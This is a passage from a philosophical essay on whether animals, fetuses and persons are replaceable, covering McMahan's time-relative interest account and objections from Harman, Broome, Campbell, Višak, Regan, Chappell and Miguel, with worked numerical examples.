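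McMahan accepts more of Singer's conclusion than most critics do. He agrees that some fetuses and newborns are replaceable when their future lives would be unusually short or poor and another child could live only if they did not. But he thinks they do have a stake in their own futures, and that even their weak interest in living gives us a reason, for their own sake, not to kill them.

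## Time-relative interests and the weaker harm of death to animals

McMahan discounts a being's stake in a future good when its psychological links to that future are weak. He uses this discount to explain why a newborn loses less by dying than a woman of thirty, but it also applies to animals. He calls the discounted stake a time-relative interest, because its strength depends on when we measure it, and he discusses the idea at length in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). On this view, the cow has much less than 50 units at stake when the farmer kills her, while the woman has only a little less than 400.

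### The formula

*present interest in living = the sum of all future goods, each multiplied by the strength of the psychological links between the being now and the being then*

Dossena (2024) explains in *O dano da morte* that the strength is a number from 0 to 1. A future good counts in full at 1, while at 0 the being has no present stake in that good, even though the same being would enjoy it.

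Suppose, for illustration, that the cow's links to herself over the next ten years average 0.2, and the woman's over her remaining forty years average 0.9. The cow's interest in living is then 50 × 0.2 = 10, and the woman's is 400 × 0.9 = 360.

These averages don't show how the links fade over time. The cow might have links of 0.6 to herself next year, 0.4 the year after and 0.3 the year after that, dropping to 0.05 by the eighth year. At 5 units a year, the next three years would account for 6.5 of her 10 units, so most of her stake is in the near future.

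The woman's loss is eight times the cow's before the discount, but her interest is 36 times as strong after it. The discount also helps with the awkward result that killing nine such cows takes away more than killing the woman does, since the nine cows' discounted interests total 90 units, against her 360.

None of this requires the cow to think about her future. McMahan explains in *Early Death and Later Suffering* that he uses "interest in" to mean having a stake in something, not being concerned about it.

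### Why the links matter

The idea comes from Parfit, who denied that it is rational to care about your future just because the person living it will be you. McMahan retells Parfit's argument in *The Time-Relative Account of Interests*. One of three identical triplets has a fatally injured body but a healthy brain. His brothers have healthy bodies, but an accident has destroyed their cerebral hemispheres. A surgeon transplants one hemisphere of the healthy brain into each brother's head, and both wake up with the injured triplet's memories and character.

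In Parfit's example, a surgeon transplants each hemisphere of an injured man's brain into the body of a different brother. People can survive the loss of a hemisphere, so if the surgeon had transplanted only one, the man would have lived on in that brother's body. With two transplants, he can't be both men, because they are different people, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Strictly speaking, he no longer exists, yet this hardly seems as bad for him as an ordinary death. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is the psychological links he has to the two men, not identity. Unlike identity, these links come in degrees, so it can make sense to care more about some parts of your future than others.

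McMahan counts several kinds of link:

- **Memory**, such as remembering today's walk next year.
- **Intention and desire**, such as forming a plan now and carrying it out later.
- **Belief and character**, when they persist over time.
- **Continuity of consciousness**, which holds as long as the same brain keeps its capacity for consciousness.

Links can also form chains. At sixty you may have forgotten being twenty, but you remember being forty, and at forty you remembered being twenty.

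Continuity of consciousness is the weakest link between a being and its later self, and the only one that a barely conscious fetus has. McMahan adapts an example from Bernard Williams to show that this link still justifies some concern about one's future. If you knew that a process would erase all your memories, beliefs and desires while your brain stayed conscious, and that someone would then torture your body, it would still seem rational to fear the torture. But McMahan thinks this link supports much less concern, if any, about distant benefits.

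Another of his cases, which Dossena quotes, tests the discount more directly. You are twenty and have a disease that will kill you painlessly within five years. A treatment would give you sixty happy years but erase your memory and radically change your character and values. At 10 units a year, refusing the treatment gives you 50 units, barely discounted. Accepting it gives you 600, but if the strength of the links falls to 0.05, your present interest in those years is 30. McMahan expects most people at least to doubt that the treatment would be wise. Someone who would take it without hesitation has less reason to accept his discount.

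### Fetuses, newborns and animals

McMahan believes that we begin to exist only when the fetal brain becomes capable of consciousness, somewhere between 22 and 28 weeks after conception. On that view, an earlier abortion harms nobody. But his argument doesn't depend on this. Even if we begin to exist at conception, an early fetus has no mind and so no psychological links to the person it may become, which means it has no stake in the long life it would have had. A later fetus has a weak stake, which the pregnant woman's interests can outweigh.

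This may seem to make it fine to injure a fetus as well. McMahan originally answered that an injured fetus grows up, and the injury then frustrates an adult's strong interests. He now thinks this answer often fails. He describes a woman who ignores medical advice during pregnancy and has a daughter with spina bifida, a defect of the spine. The condition shapes the daughter's whole life, including her work, her friends and whom she marries. As an adult, she may reasonably prefer the life she has to a healthier one without those people. McMahan therefore compares the injury to having a less well-off child in place of a better-off one, as the second of Parfit's two women did. He infers that the second woman's choice must also be more seriously wrong than people usually think.

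Millum (2015), in *Age and Death*, uses an illustrative strength of 0.25 for a newborn's links to her future. If she dies with eighty years ahead of her at 10 units a year, she loses 800 units, but her present interest in them is 200, well below the woman's 360. As the child's mind develops, her interest grows even though she has fewer years left. Millum thinks most of the relevant links are in place by about age five.

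McMahan cites attitudes to miscarriage as part of his evidence that people already think this way. He estimates that at least two in three human conceptions end in natural death before birth. Many people believe that we exist from conception, yet societies spend little on preventing these deaths. Bradley suggests that early death might harm a fetus greatly but matter less because the fetus has low moral status. Millum replies that we usually decide how much a harm matters by asking how bad it is for the victim, and that nobody seems to regard a miscarried embryo as the victim of an immense harm. Low spending is fairly weak evidence by itself, since many people may not know how common these deaths are.

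Most animals, unlike human infants, never outgrow the discount for weak psychological connections to their future. A cow's death therefore counts for less than the good life she loses would suggest. Her pain today is not discounted in this way, because she feels it now. This gives people who object to factory farming but not to painless slaughter a reason they often lack for treating pain and death so differently.

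### Eating humanely reared animals

McMahan (2008), in *Eating animals the nice way*, considers what he calls benign carnivorism, in which farm animals live well, die painlessly, and are replaced by new animals with equally good lives. He compares an animal's interest in living with the interests of twenty people who could each have one meal from its meat. Their interest is only in the *extra* pleasure they would get from meat rather than from a plant-based meal, which lasts a few minutes. He thinks it very unlikely that this pleasure could outweigh years of an animal's life, even if we heavily discount the animal's interest in living, so he does not conclude that we may eat these animals.

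To match the cow's 10 units, each of the twenty diners would need half a unit of extra pleasure, as much as the woman gets in eighteen days. A cow feeds more than twenty people, but even if she provided a thousand meals, each diner would still need 0.01 units, or about what the woman gets in nine hours.

McMahan says that people don't help their case for eating meat by insisting that eating is one of life's great pleasures, because animals enjoy eating too, and the cow would have had several meals a day for years if it had not been killed.

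Like Salt, McMahan rejects the defence that the animals owe their lives to the farmer. Even if being created is good for a cow, once she exists the farmer can't justify killing her by pointing to her past happiness.

His objection does not assume that animals have the same rights as persons. He thinks it would be permissible to kill one chimpanzee painlessly if its organs would save two five-year-old children, but not to kill a third child for the same purpose. He also imagines animals engineered to die at the age when a farmer would have killed them. Raising them for food seems to him just as wrong, but he finds this hard to justify, since nobody would have to kill them.

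In his later essay *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, McMahan puts more weight on differences between species. He suspects that only much simpler animals have no links to their future. Killing one of them painlessly would be like preventing a similar animal from coming into existence. He thinks pigs have stronger links than cows, and cows stronger links than chickens. He suggests that the pleasure such an animal would get from eating over the next month might alone outweigh the diners' extra pleasure. The discount therefore makes humane farming easier to defend, but on McMahan's view it probably doesn't justify the practice.

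### Harman on pain and death

Harman (2011), in *The Moral Significance of Animal Pain and Animal Death*, denies that an animal's pain can matter greatly if its death matters little. She limits her claim to animals such as dogs, cats, cows and pigs, and argues roughly as follows:

1. If causing animals intense pain is wrong unless something justifies it, this is partly because animals have moral status, and significantly harming a being with moral status is wrong unless something justifies it.
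2. Painlessly killing a healthy animal in its prime significantly harms it.
3. So if causing an animal intense pain needs a justification, killing it painlessly does too.

Harman argues that death can harm an animal even if it only deprives the animal of a benefit. Someone who makes you deaf also deprives you only of a benefit, and has plainly harmed you. This answers the objection that depriving someone of a benefit is often harmless, as when you write an acquaintance a cheque on a whim and then tear it up, which needs no justification. McMahan can accept Harman's answer. He denies that the killing harms the animal *significantly*, because the animal has so little present stake in what it loses.

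Harman attacks this reply with the case of Tommy, a horse with a serious illness. Without treatment, he will live comfortably for five years, suffer horribly for several months and then die. If a vet operates now, he will suffer much less severely for two weeks and then have fifteen healthy years. Operating is obviously permissible. But Harman assumes that a horse has practically no psychological links to itself five years later. If so, McMahan's account implies that Tommy now has a strong interest in avoiding the two painful weeks and none in avoiding the later agony or in living longer. Harman compares him with Billy, a cow whose agony would start soon without surgery. The account can justify Billy's operation but not Tommy's, while Harman thinks both are permissible for the same basic reason.

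McMahan replies that Harman has counted only Tommy's present interests. Suppose recovering from surgery would cause Tommy 5 units of suffering, the agony five years later would cause 40, and the psychological links between Tommy now and Tommy then have a strength of 0.1. His present interest in avoiding the agony is 40 × 0.1 = 4, slightly less than his interest of 5 in avoiding surgery. But if the vet does nothing, he will be alive when the agony arrives and will have an interest of 40 in avoiding it. She has to consider that future interest too, so she should operate.

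This seems a good answer about what the vet should do. But Dossena points out that if only present interests gave Tommy self-interested reasons, then Tommy, were he able to choose, would have to refuse the operation even though it is good for him. Dossena suggests that interests we know we will have later also give us indirect reasons now. This makes better sense of Tommy's case, but it weakens the idea that a distant future matters less to an individual who is only weakly linked to it.

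### Choosing when to measure an interest

Broome's objection, from *Weighing Lives* (2004), also involves a treatment given now that prevents a harm much later. A doctor has two patients, a newborn and a young adult, each with a disease that will have no effect for thirty years and then kill them unless she treats it now. She can treat only one patient.

Suppose the adult is 25 and anyone who gets the treatment will live to 80. The treatment would give the newborn fifty extra years, worth 500 units, and the adult twenty-five, worth 250. If the strength of their links to those distant years is 0.05 for the newborn and 0.6 for the adult, their present interests are 25 and 150, so the doctor should apparently treat the adult. Thirty years later, both patients are adults with links of about 0.9. Their interests are then 450 and 225, and the doctor should wish she had treated the newborn instead,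 which Broome calls incoherent.

Millum proposes measuring each patient's interest at the time death would occur. On this view, the doctor should treat the newborn, because one of the two patients will die in thirty years whatever the doctor does, and by then the former newborn will have more to lose. McMahan reports that he and Broome agreed in 2013 that the objection rested on a misinterpretation of the account.

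Broome later argued that when he looks back now, he can see how much he would have lost by dying in infancy, though he accepts that his interest in living was weak at the time. McMahan answers that nobody can ever frustrate such a backward-looking interest, because if Broome had died as an infant, there would have been no adult Broome to have it.

The choice of time also affects which patients a hospital should treat first. Millum imagines a drug that can save one newborn from death or another from blindness, and assumes for the example that blindness halves the value of each year of life. The second baby will live for eighty years either way, so preventing her blindness gains the equivalent of forty healthy years. Saving the first baby gains eighty years, but multiplied by a discount factor of 0.25 they count as only twenty. Preventing blindness therefore does twice as much good as preventing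 a death, a result that Millum welcomes but many parents would not. He allows that the hospital might still have a reason to save the dying baby first, because she is worse off.

Richard Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to the account, worries about how to combine the interests someone has at different times. McMahan says we should consider all the interests an act affects, but we can't simply add them up. Suppose two people, aged 20 and 40, die today, and each would otherwise have had twenty more equally happy years. The older person has had an interest in those years at twice as many past moments. If we added up the interests, her death would be a far greater harm, which isn't plausible.

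Chappell's solution is to count only the strongest interest that a person has in an event at any time in her life. This works for Tommy, whose interest in avoiding the agony is strongest when he is in it. But to preserve McMahan's discount for the cow, the rule must leave out interests that she would have later if she lived but will never have if the farmer kills her. If the farmer spared her, she would have a full-strength interest in each year's pleasures during that year, and counting those interests would bring her stake back up to 50.

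### The interests that death prevents

In *Killing and the Time-relative Interest Account*, Nils Holtug (2011) argues that McMahan's account assumes an implausible "actualist" view, on which satisfying a future interest matters only if that interest will exist. He thinks McMahan has no good reason to leave out interests that will not exist, and that doing so makes some satisfactions that seem important count for nothing. He also argues that the account does not have the implications for killing that McMahan claims.

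McMahan uses a case to show how serious the difficulty is. An animal has a condition that will soon kill it painlessly. If we save it, it will have a few days of moderate happiness, five neutral years and then weeks of intense suffering that nobody can prevent. It now has a strong interest in the happy days and a weak one in avoiding the distant suffering. If only its present interests count, saving it could be better. McMahan concedes that this is a counterexample to his account as it stands. His reply about Tommy does not work here, because if the animal dies now, it will never have the later interest in avoiding pain.

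But if we count that possible interest, it seems we must also count possible interests in happiness. The cow's 50 units would then count in full, and a fetus would have a strong claim against abortion.

McMahan tries to avoid this with the Asymmetry, the common view that we have a reason not to create someone miserable but no corresponding reason to create someone happy. He thinks that letting an animal live on when it has no links to its future is much like creating a new animal, so the same principle applies. On this view, we have a reason to spare the animal its distant suffering, even though it does not yet have an interest in avoiding that suffering.

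He adds that possible happiness can still offset suffering, even if it gives us no reason to keep the animal alive. Otherwise, we would have a reason against creating almost any animal, since nearly every life contains some pain. If an animal with no links to its future faced a few days of suffering followed by years of greater happiness, we could either save it or let it die.

McMahan is less satisfied with the result for an animal that has some links to its future, as most farm animals do. Its interest in avoiding pain tomorrow is fairly strong, but its interest in happiness several years away is much weaker. It might therefore be better to let such an animal die, even though its future would be good overall. McMahan admits that this is implausible, though not highly so.

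McMahan's solution depends heavily on the Asymmetry, which Singer rejects. Someone who agrees with Singer that creating happiness is good will want to count the cow's possible happiness as well. McMahan also considers a weaker version, on which possible happiness gives us some reason to create a being or keep it alive, but less than possible suffering gives us to refrain. This fits better with his later view that we do have a reason to create happy beings. But then the cow's 10 units may no longer measure everything that counts against killing her.

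### Campbell's three options

Tim Campbell argues that we should give up the belief that saving a young adult matters more than saving a newborn. McMahan, in *In Defense of the Time-Relative Interest Account*, sets out Campbell's case before answering it. We have to choose among three outcomes for two newborns, Alex and Ben:

| | Outcome X | Outcome Y | Outcome Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex | dies as a newborn | dies at 30 | dies at 70 |
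| Ben | dies at 80 | dies at 80 | dies as a newborn |

In X, Alex dies as a newborn and Ben lives. In Y, Alex dies at 30 and Ben lives. In Z, Alex is saved at 30 and Ben dies as a newborn. We should choose Y over X, since Alex gets thirty years and Ben loses nothing. Anyone who prioritizes saving young adults over newborns should choose Z over Y. But we should choose X over Z, because a newborn dies either way and Ben in X lives ten years longer than Alex in Z. These three judgements form a cycle. Campbell thinks the preference for young adults is the least plausible of them, and rejects it.

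McMahan keeps all three judgements and accepts the circle. To explain why it is harmless, he imagines that each baby would die immediately after beginning to exist, when it has no stake in its future. On his account, that is much like never existing. So if we compare X with Y, Alex's thirty years are like a benefit we give by creating someone. If we compare Y with Z, Alex will reach 30 either way, and will have a strong interest in the next forty years. The same years of life matter more in one comparison than in another, so McMahan is not surprised that the rankings form a circle.

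Campbell also asks what we should do when all three outcomes are available. McMahan chooses Y, because both Alex and Ben get something good. Yet if only Y and Z are available, he chooses Z. This violates contraction consistency, the principle that removing an option we wouldn't have chosen shouldn't change our choice among the others. McMahan replies that when X is available, Alex is no longer certain to become an adult with a strong interest in living on. Alex can't reasonably complain that we gave him thirty years when he might have had none.

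That reply is coherent, but it is hard to accept that Alex should die at 30 instead of 70 just because we could also have let him die as a baby. McMahan points out that problems about creating people have undermined other principles that seemed secure. Someone who finds contraction consistency more certain than any judgement about newborns will side with Campbell.

### From weak interests to replacement

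In his 2025 article on Singer, McMahan argues that some animals, fetuses and newborns are replaceable in principle because their interests are weak. He believes that our reason to satisfy an existing being's interest in a benefit is stronger than our impersonal reason to produce the same benefit by creating someone. But if the existing being's interest is weak enough, the impersonal reason can outweigh the reason to satisfy that interest.

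Suppose an impersonal reason has half the weight of a reason based on an interest. A new cow with 50 units ahead of her would then count for 25, more than the present cow's interest of 10. A new woman with 400 units ahead of her would count for 200, less than the present woman's interest of 360. Two new women would count for 400, however, which is one reason McMahan also relies on a deontological constraint, a moral limit on what we may do to someone even for a greater good. He thinks such constraints are weaker for beings with simpler minds, so they need not rule out replacing a cow or a newborn.

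This gives the farmer an argument that McMahan's 2008 article did not offer. There he said that we generally give little or no weight to impersonal reasons to create individuals, so the next cow's happiness added almost nothing to the diners' pleasure as a justification for the killing. If her happiness has substantial weight, the farmer no longer has to justify the killing by the taste of the meat alone.

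But the calculation leaves out the impersonal value of the present cow's own remaining years. In his essay on suffering and death, McMahan was unsure whether to add that value to the interest-based reason for keeping an animal alive. If we add it, the reasons against killing the cow total 35 units, 25 for the impersonal value and 10 for her interest. An equally happy successor still counts for only 25. A successor would need a life worth 70 units to count for 35, so a farmer who replaced a healthy cow with another just like her would not have made up for killing her.

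## The case that no sentient being is replaceable

On McMahan's account, the farmer's cow is hard to replace, but a successor with a good enough life could still make up for killing her. Other philosophers think no successor could, however happy she was. Some of them say that creating a successor benefits nobody, so nothing offsets the first cow's loss. Others say the farmer had no right to make the exchange, whatever good came of it.

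### Why creating a happy animal may benefit nobody

Tatjana Višak (2013), in *Killing Happy Animals*, asks why people who think it wrong to kick a pig think it fine to kill one. She was writing in the Netherlands, where about 16 million people lived alongside 12 million pigs and more animal-friendly farms had wide support. She thinks the usual defence of such farms is utilitarian and depends on the total view. A utilitarian who holds the prior existence view can reject that defence.

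The case against replacement goes roughly like this:

1. What matters is how individuals benefit or suffer, not how much well-being the world contains.
2. To benefit someone is to make things better for her than they would otherwise have been.
3. If the farmer never breeds a successor, there is no successor for whom things could be worse.
4. So breeding the successor does not benefit her, and her 50 units do not make up for the 50 that the first cow lost.

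Salt's similar point about never existing did not address the impersonal reading. Step 1 rules that reading out, because according to Step 1, extra happiness does not count in favour of an act that benefits no one.

The argument doesn't also imply that death is harmless, because the first cow exists in both outcomes the farmer is choosing between, while her successor exists in only one.

The argument implies that neither the cow nor the woman in the example is replaceable. Even if killing her would allow a million happy people to exist, that would not count in favour of killing her. McMahan thinks this is the only form of utilitarianism that can avoid making persons replaceable.

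The prior existence view does not rule out every exchange, however. Višak observes that on a dairy farm the replacement calf already exists, because cows have to give birth to produce milk, and the farmer would kill the calf if she didn't take an older cow's place. The calf's interests therefore count. If the farmer could keep only one of the two, and the calf had more good years ahead, the view would favour killing the older cow. It could still condemn the farmer for breeding more animals than he was willing to keep.

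### Can existing be better than never existing?

Holtug rejects the claim that nobody benefits from coming into existence. In *On the value of coming into existence* (2001), he argues that existing can be better or worse for a person than never existing, and even that not coming into existence can, in a sense, harm someone. He defended the comparison again in a chapter of *The Ethics of Killing Animals* (2015), which Višak edited with Robert Garner. Zuolo cites that chapter as a critique of Višak's argument.

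In 2001, Holtug relied on a definition of zero value. If the successor never exists, nothing is good or bad for her, so he would say non-existence has zero value for her. Her life would be worth 50, which is more than zero, so living is better for her than never living. If that is right, the farmer does benefit her by breeding her, and a utilitarian who cares only about benefits to individuals can weigh that benefit against the first cow's loss.

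Krister Bykvist and Tim Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, point out that the definition confuses having no value with having zero value. Ice at zero degrees is colder than boiling water, but the number seven isn't, because it has no temperature. A cow who never exists seems more like the number seven. Bykvist and Campbell report that Holtug has given up the definition because of this objection. Existence and nonexistence might still be comparable on some other basis, but the comparison has lost its simplest support, and Višak seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

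### The misery objection

Višak's argument applies equally to miserable lives, which is a problem. Bykvist and Campbell describe Tommy, a child who is born with a painful condition and whose whole life is wretched. Had his parents not conceived him, he would not have existed to be better off. So if creating a happy cow doesn't benefit her, creating Tommy doesn't harm him.

As Singer objected, the prior existence view therefore gives us no reason, for Tommy's own sake, not to conceive him. The same is true of animals. Suppose a breeder would get slight enjoyment from producing a calf whose inherited disease would make its life worth minus 50. While he is deciding, the calf is merely possible, so only his enjoyment counts and the view favours breeding. Once the calf is born, its suffering counts in full, and he should kill it at once to end that suffering. Delon notes that the view gives us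 no direct reason to avoid breeding animals whose genetic defects will make them miserable, even though it is wrong to make them suffer once they exist. This is awkward for anyone who rejects replacement out of concern for farm animals.

Someone could reply that Tommy's life is bad *for him*, whether or not it is worse for him than never existing, and that this is reason enough not to create him. But the successor's life is good *for her* in the same sense, so Singer can again ask why that isn't a reason to create her. If it is, it may offset the first cow's loss. Delon leaves open whether a non-comparative benefit like this can make up for a harm such as death.

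Blocking replacement without ignoring misery seems to require treating the creation of happy beings differently from the creation of miserable ones. Melinda Roberts (2025) offers such a view about people in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*. On her view, it counts against an outcome if anyone who exists in it is left badly off, but creating happy people is neutral, within limits. If we extend her view to animals, the breeder has a reason not to create the sick calf, but creating the happy successor does not count in the farmer's favor.

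Roberts sets these limits because of an argument by Broome. Suppose the farmer could breed a particular successor and give her a life worth either 50 or 60. If adding her is neutral in both cases, meaning that the world is exactly as good as it would be without her, then the two outcomes must be equally good. But the second is better for her and worse for nobody. Roberts therefore says that adding someone is neutral only if no other outcome would have been better for that individual.

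Višak has also revised her view. In a review of *The Ethics of Killing Animals*, Jeff Sebo reports that her 2015 chapter defends what she calls "saturating-counterpart person-affecting utilitarianism". The idea comes from Christopher Meacham's *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, which aims to solve the Non-Identity Problem, as the plain prior existence view cannot. Meacham's theory pairs the individuals in two outcomes, even if they are different individuals, until one outcome has nobody left to pair. Parfit's second woman then does wrong because the child she has is worse off than its counterpart, the healthy child she could have had. But sparing the farmer's cow results in one cow and replacing her results in two, so one of the two has no counterpart. If we pair the present cow with herself, replacement leaves her 50 units worse off, and her unpaired successor's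 welfare doesn't offset that loss.

These views get both cases right, but they have to explain why a newcomer's misery should matter so much more than a newcomer's happiness. In the same collection as Višak's chapter, Shelly Kagan defends the total view partly because it treats pleasure and pain alike, and he accepts that some animals are therefore replaceable. Readers who find the unequal treatment arbitrary will probably agree with him, but anyone who finds it obvious that we must not create Tommy but may decline to create a happy child already accepts the asymmetry that Višak's conclusion depends on.

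### Regan's charge that utilitarians treat animals as containers

The American philosopher Tom Regan rejected utilitarianism rather than trying to repair it. Singer had compared sentient beings to receptacles to explain the total view, and in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), Regan used the same comparison as an objection to utilitarianism. He argued that if a cow matters only because of the pleasure she contains, then utilitarians don't value the cow at all.

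Regan held that every subject-of-a-life has inherent value. A subject-of-a-life is an individual with beliefs, desires, memories and some sense of the future, whose life can go well or badly for it. Its inherent value doesn't depend on how happy it is or how useful it is to others, and all subjects-of-a-life have it equally. Regan concluded that they each have a right to respectful treatment, and that we violate this right if we harm one merely because the overall results would be better.

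On this view, the farmer can't cancel the wrong by breeding another cow. The successor has inherent value of her own and the same right not to die for the sake of the next cow. But her value does not replace the first cow's, because inherent value is not a quantity that the farmer is supposed to maintain.

Regan thought that mentally normal mammals aged one or more clearly qualify, and he was inclined to give others the benefit of the doubt. So his main argument doesn't cover every sentient being. It leaves open whether an animal that felt pain and pleasure but had no memories or desires would be replaceable.

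Regan also did not think that every death is equally harmful. He imagined four people and a dog in a lifeboat that can hold only four of them. He would put the dog overboard, because a person loses more by dying, and he said the same would be true if a million dogs were at stake. But everyone in the lifeboat will drown unless one of them goes overboard, while the farmer's cow is in no danger until the farmer decides to replace her with another cow.

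### Chappell's reply

Scott Wilson (2006), in *Respect of Utilitarianism*, replies to Regan that pleasures are states of individuals, so anyone who values a pleasure thereby values the individual who has it. This is true, but a farmer could value each cow in this way while her pleasure lasted and then replace her with another.

Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Value Receptacles*, takes the accusation more seriously. He agrees that it would be perverse to care about pleasure without caring whom it benefits. Suppose Bob is in agony, and a utilitarian relieves him only because she wants the universe to contain less agony, without considering his interests. Chappell contrasts her with a utilitarian who relieves the pain because it is bad for Bob. If both came to believe that pain was somehow good for Bob, only the second would stop trying to get rid of it.

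But caring about what is good for individuals doesn't fully answer the charge, because someone could still treat those individuals as interchangeable. Chappell imagines a consequentialist called Connie who faces two poison victims with enough anti-venom for one. Connie works out that total happiness will be the same whichever she saves, so she feels completely indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell thinks Connie is making a deep moral mistake.

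He traces her mistake to token-monistic utilitarianism, the belief that only one thing, total welfare, is good in itself. His alternative, token-pluralistic utilitarianism, treats each individual's welfare as a separate good. Someone who holds this view wants each of the two victims to live, so she feels torn rather than indifferent, although she has no more reason to save one than the other.

Chappell illustrates the difference with two other choices. If you could have an equally pleasant massage on your left foot or your right, you would have no reason to feel torn, because you just want the pleasure. If you could save only a great painting or an equally great sculpture from a fire, you would lose something distinctive either way. He says people are like the artworks. Similarly, an investor who spends 5 dollars to earn 10 has nothing to regret, but someone who harms one person to give another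 a larger benefit does, even if it was the right choice, because the benefit outweighs the harm without cancelling it.

Seth Lazar objected that Chappell had invented a position that nobody needs to defend. Total well-being consists of everyone's individual well-being, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must also value the parts for their own sake. Chappell (2018) replies in *Constitutive Instrumentality*, whose title comes from his account of the massage. The pleasure in your left foot is part of your overall pleasure, not a cause of it, yet you seem to care about it only as a way of making up the whole. If that is possible for pleasures, a utilitarian could care about people in the same way, and Connie seems to.

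Chappell's theory improves how a utilitarian regards the farmer's cow. The farmer should want this cow to flourish for her own sake, and if he kills her, he should regret it for her sake even when he has done the right thing. But if her successor would have 60 units where she would have had 50, a token-pluralistic utilitarian who holds the total view still has to favour the exchange. Regan objected to the killing as well as the attitude behind it, so the farmer's regret doesn't fully answer him.

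Chappell does suggest a way to protect persons from being replaced for small gains. A utilitarian could count it as bad in itself when death cuts short someone's plans and projects. If this made the woman's death worse by 100 units, a successor would need more than 500 units, instead of 400, to make up for it. A cow with no plans would get no extra protection, though, and a sufficiently happy successor could still make up for the woman's death. Chappell leaves open whether utilitarians should also give more weight to people who actually exist than to happier people they might create.

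The theory is also harder to apply to the successor than to the cow. Before the successor exists, the farmer cannot want her to flourish for her own sake, since there is no particular cow for him to care about. Chappell answers that we can still want separate things for the sake of the world. We can want Bill to have a happy child and want Max to have one too, and regret the absence of whichever child is never born. He concedes that this sounds less convincing when the choice is whether the hundredth child born in 2500 will be a boy or a girl. If possible individuals are interchangeable, he says, that is a problem for every moral theory. Their interchangeability would also suggest a reason to treat the existing cow differently from her possible successors, although Chappell doesn't draw that conclusion.

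Ralf Bader, who defends a kind of utilitarianism, thinks the charge succeeds against impersonal versions. He argues in *Person-affecting utilitarianism* that they sacrifice what is good for persons to an impersonal good and so treat persons as mere containers for it. He also thinks a person-affecting theory can't add up welfare across populations of different sizes unless we can compare existing with never existing, and he considers that comparison metaphysically dubious. A utilitarian who compared only populations of the same size could not say that a successor's life makes up for a killing. But such a utilitarian might not be able to condemn the replacement either, because it changes how many individuals ever live.

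### Does the killing cause the new life?

In *Against Animal Replaceability*, Ricardo Miguel argues that animals aren't replaceable even if we accept hedonism, the total view and the aim of producing the most good. When a cow is killed and replaced, he claims, her successor's happiness is irrelevant to whether killing her is permissible, because that happiness isn't a consequence of the killing.

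Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences, so a good can make up for a killing only if the killing brings it about. Miguel illustrates this with a lynx that escaped from an animal park in Wales in 2017 and was shot dead. If another lynx had been born in the park soon afterwards and had an equally good life, that life would not have justified the shooting, because the second lynx would have lived anyway.

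On a farm, the successor's life does depend on the first cow's death. But slaughtering a cow does not by itself produce a calf. Someone also has to breed the calf, feed it and look after it. Miguel proposes as a general rule that something resulting from a series of acts is not a consequence of any one of them alone. Under this rule, the killing's only consequence is the first cow's loss, so the utilitarian has to condemn it.

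Miguel knows that the restriction will look designed to get the result he wants, so he gives other reasons to accept it. Suppose you save someone's life, and a stranger murders somebody else because you succeeded. Without some restriction, the murder might make your rescue wrong. It also seems odd that sparing a pregnant woman could be wrong because her descendant becomes a dictator. Miguel can say that the atrocities don't count against sparing her, because they result from the dictator's acts as well as yours.

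A farmer might try to avoid the restriction by building a machine that kills one cow and raises the next at the push of a button. Miguel answers that the farmer would still have had to set up the machine, so the new life would still result from more than one act.

The more serious objection is that the farmer can judge the whole series of acts rather than each act separately. Killing one cow and raising another together produce as much happiness as sparing the first cow, so a utilitarian who judges series of acts should allow it. Miguel replies that he was defending only the standard theory, which judges acts one at a time. He also suggests that one wrong act might make the whole series wrong, and he doubts that people can choose a series that includes other people's acts. But a small farmer could do all of it himself, and Miguel admits that he has no answer for people who agree on a plan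 and carry it out together, as farmers and slaughterhouses do.

The restriction may also exclude too much. Most of what we achieve depends on further acts, often by other people. A donor who pays for malaria nets saves nobody unless other people deliver and hang them. If Miguel is right, the lives saved aren't a consequence of her donation, and it is hard to see why a utilitarian should recommend donating.

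Worse, the restriction seems to exclude the cow's own future welfare. If the farmer spares her, she will have ten good years only if he goes on feeding and sheltering her. Her 50 units would therefore be a consequence of thousands of later acts as well as of sparing her. But if we leave out those years, we can no longer say that killing her is much worse than sparing her. Miguel would need some reason to count the later acts of care when they benefit the first cow and to ignore them when they benefit the second.

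### The problem of numbers

McMahan accepts that some animals are replaceable but wants to show that persons are not. Giving more weight to existing individuals than to newcomers is not enough to show this. The woman's discounted interest in living is 360. Suppose creating a good counts only a quarter as much as preserving one for somebody who already has an interest in it. A newcomer with sixty good years at 10 units a year would have 600 units, which would count for 150.

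One newcomer is then far from enough to justify killing the woman. Two are also too few, because they count for 300 and the total against killing her is 360. Three are enough, because they count for 450. But if we also include the impersonal value of the woman's own remaining years, a quarter of 400, the total against killing her rises to 460, and it would take four newcomers to justify killing her.

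Giving newcomers less weight only postpones the result:

| Weight of creating a good | Value of each newcomer | Newcomers needed to outweigh 360 |
|---|---|---|
| one half | 300 | 2 |
| one quarter | 150 | 3 |
| one tenth | 60 | 7 |
| one hundredth | 6 | 61 |

The newcomers could even be animals. At a quarter weight, a cow with 50 units ahead of her counts for 12.5, so 29 happy cows would outweigh the woman's interest. A utilitarian could avoid this by giving newcomers no weight, but McMahan thinks the misery objection rules that out. He says the problem of numbers is one reason he can't accept any form of utilitarianism.

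### How a constraint protects the woman

McMahan's solution is a deontological constraint against killing anyone who has not made themselves liable to be killed, as an attacker might. The constraint leaves her 360 unchanged, so the three newcomers' lives may still be worth more in total than her interest in living, but that doesn't entitle anyone to kill her for them.

McMahan doesn't think constraints are absolute, so replacing a person could in principle be permissible in extreme conditions. Suppose the constraint can be overridden only when the good at stake is a thousand times greater than the victim's interest. The killer would then have to create more than 2,400 newcomers at 150 units each. McMahan thinks it is enough if killing a person to replace her is never permissible in practice. But one objection to utilitarianism is that enough newcomers could outweigh the woman, and on his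 view they still could. An absolute constraint would avoid this, but it would also forbid killing one innocent person to save millions.

The constraint also seems to forbid only harming or killing people, not failing to save them. Suppose a hospital can pay either for an operation that will save the woman or for fertility treatment that will produce three children. Nobody would be killing her, so the hospital should apparently compare 450 with 360 and let her die. Few people would accept that. McMahan could avoid this conclusion by giving newcomers much less weight, but he relies on their weight to say that some newborns and animals are replaceable.

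### Why the constraint may not protect the cow

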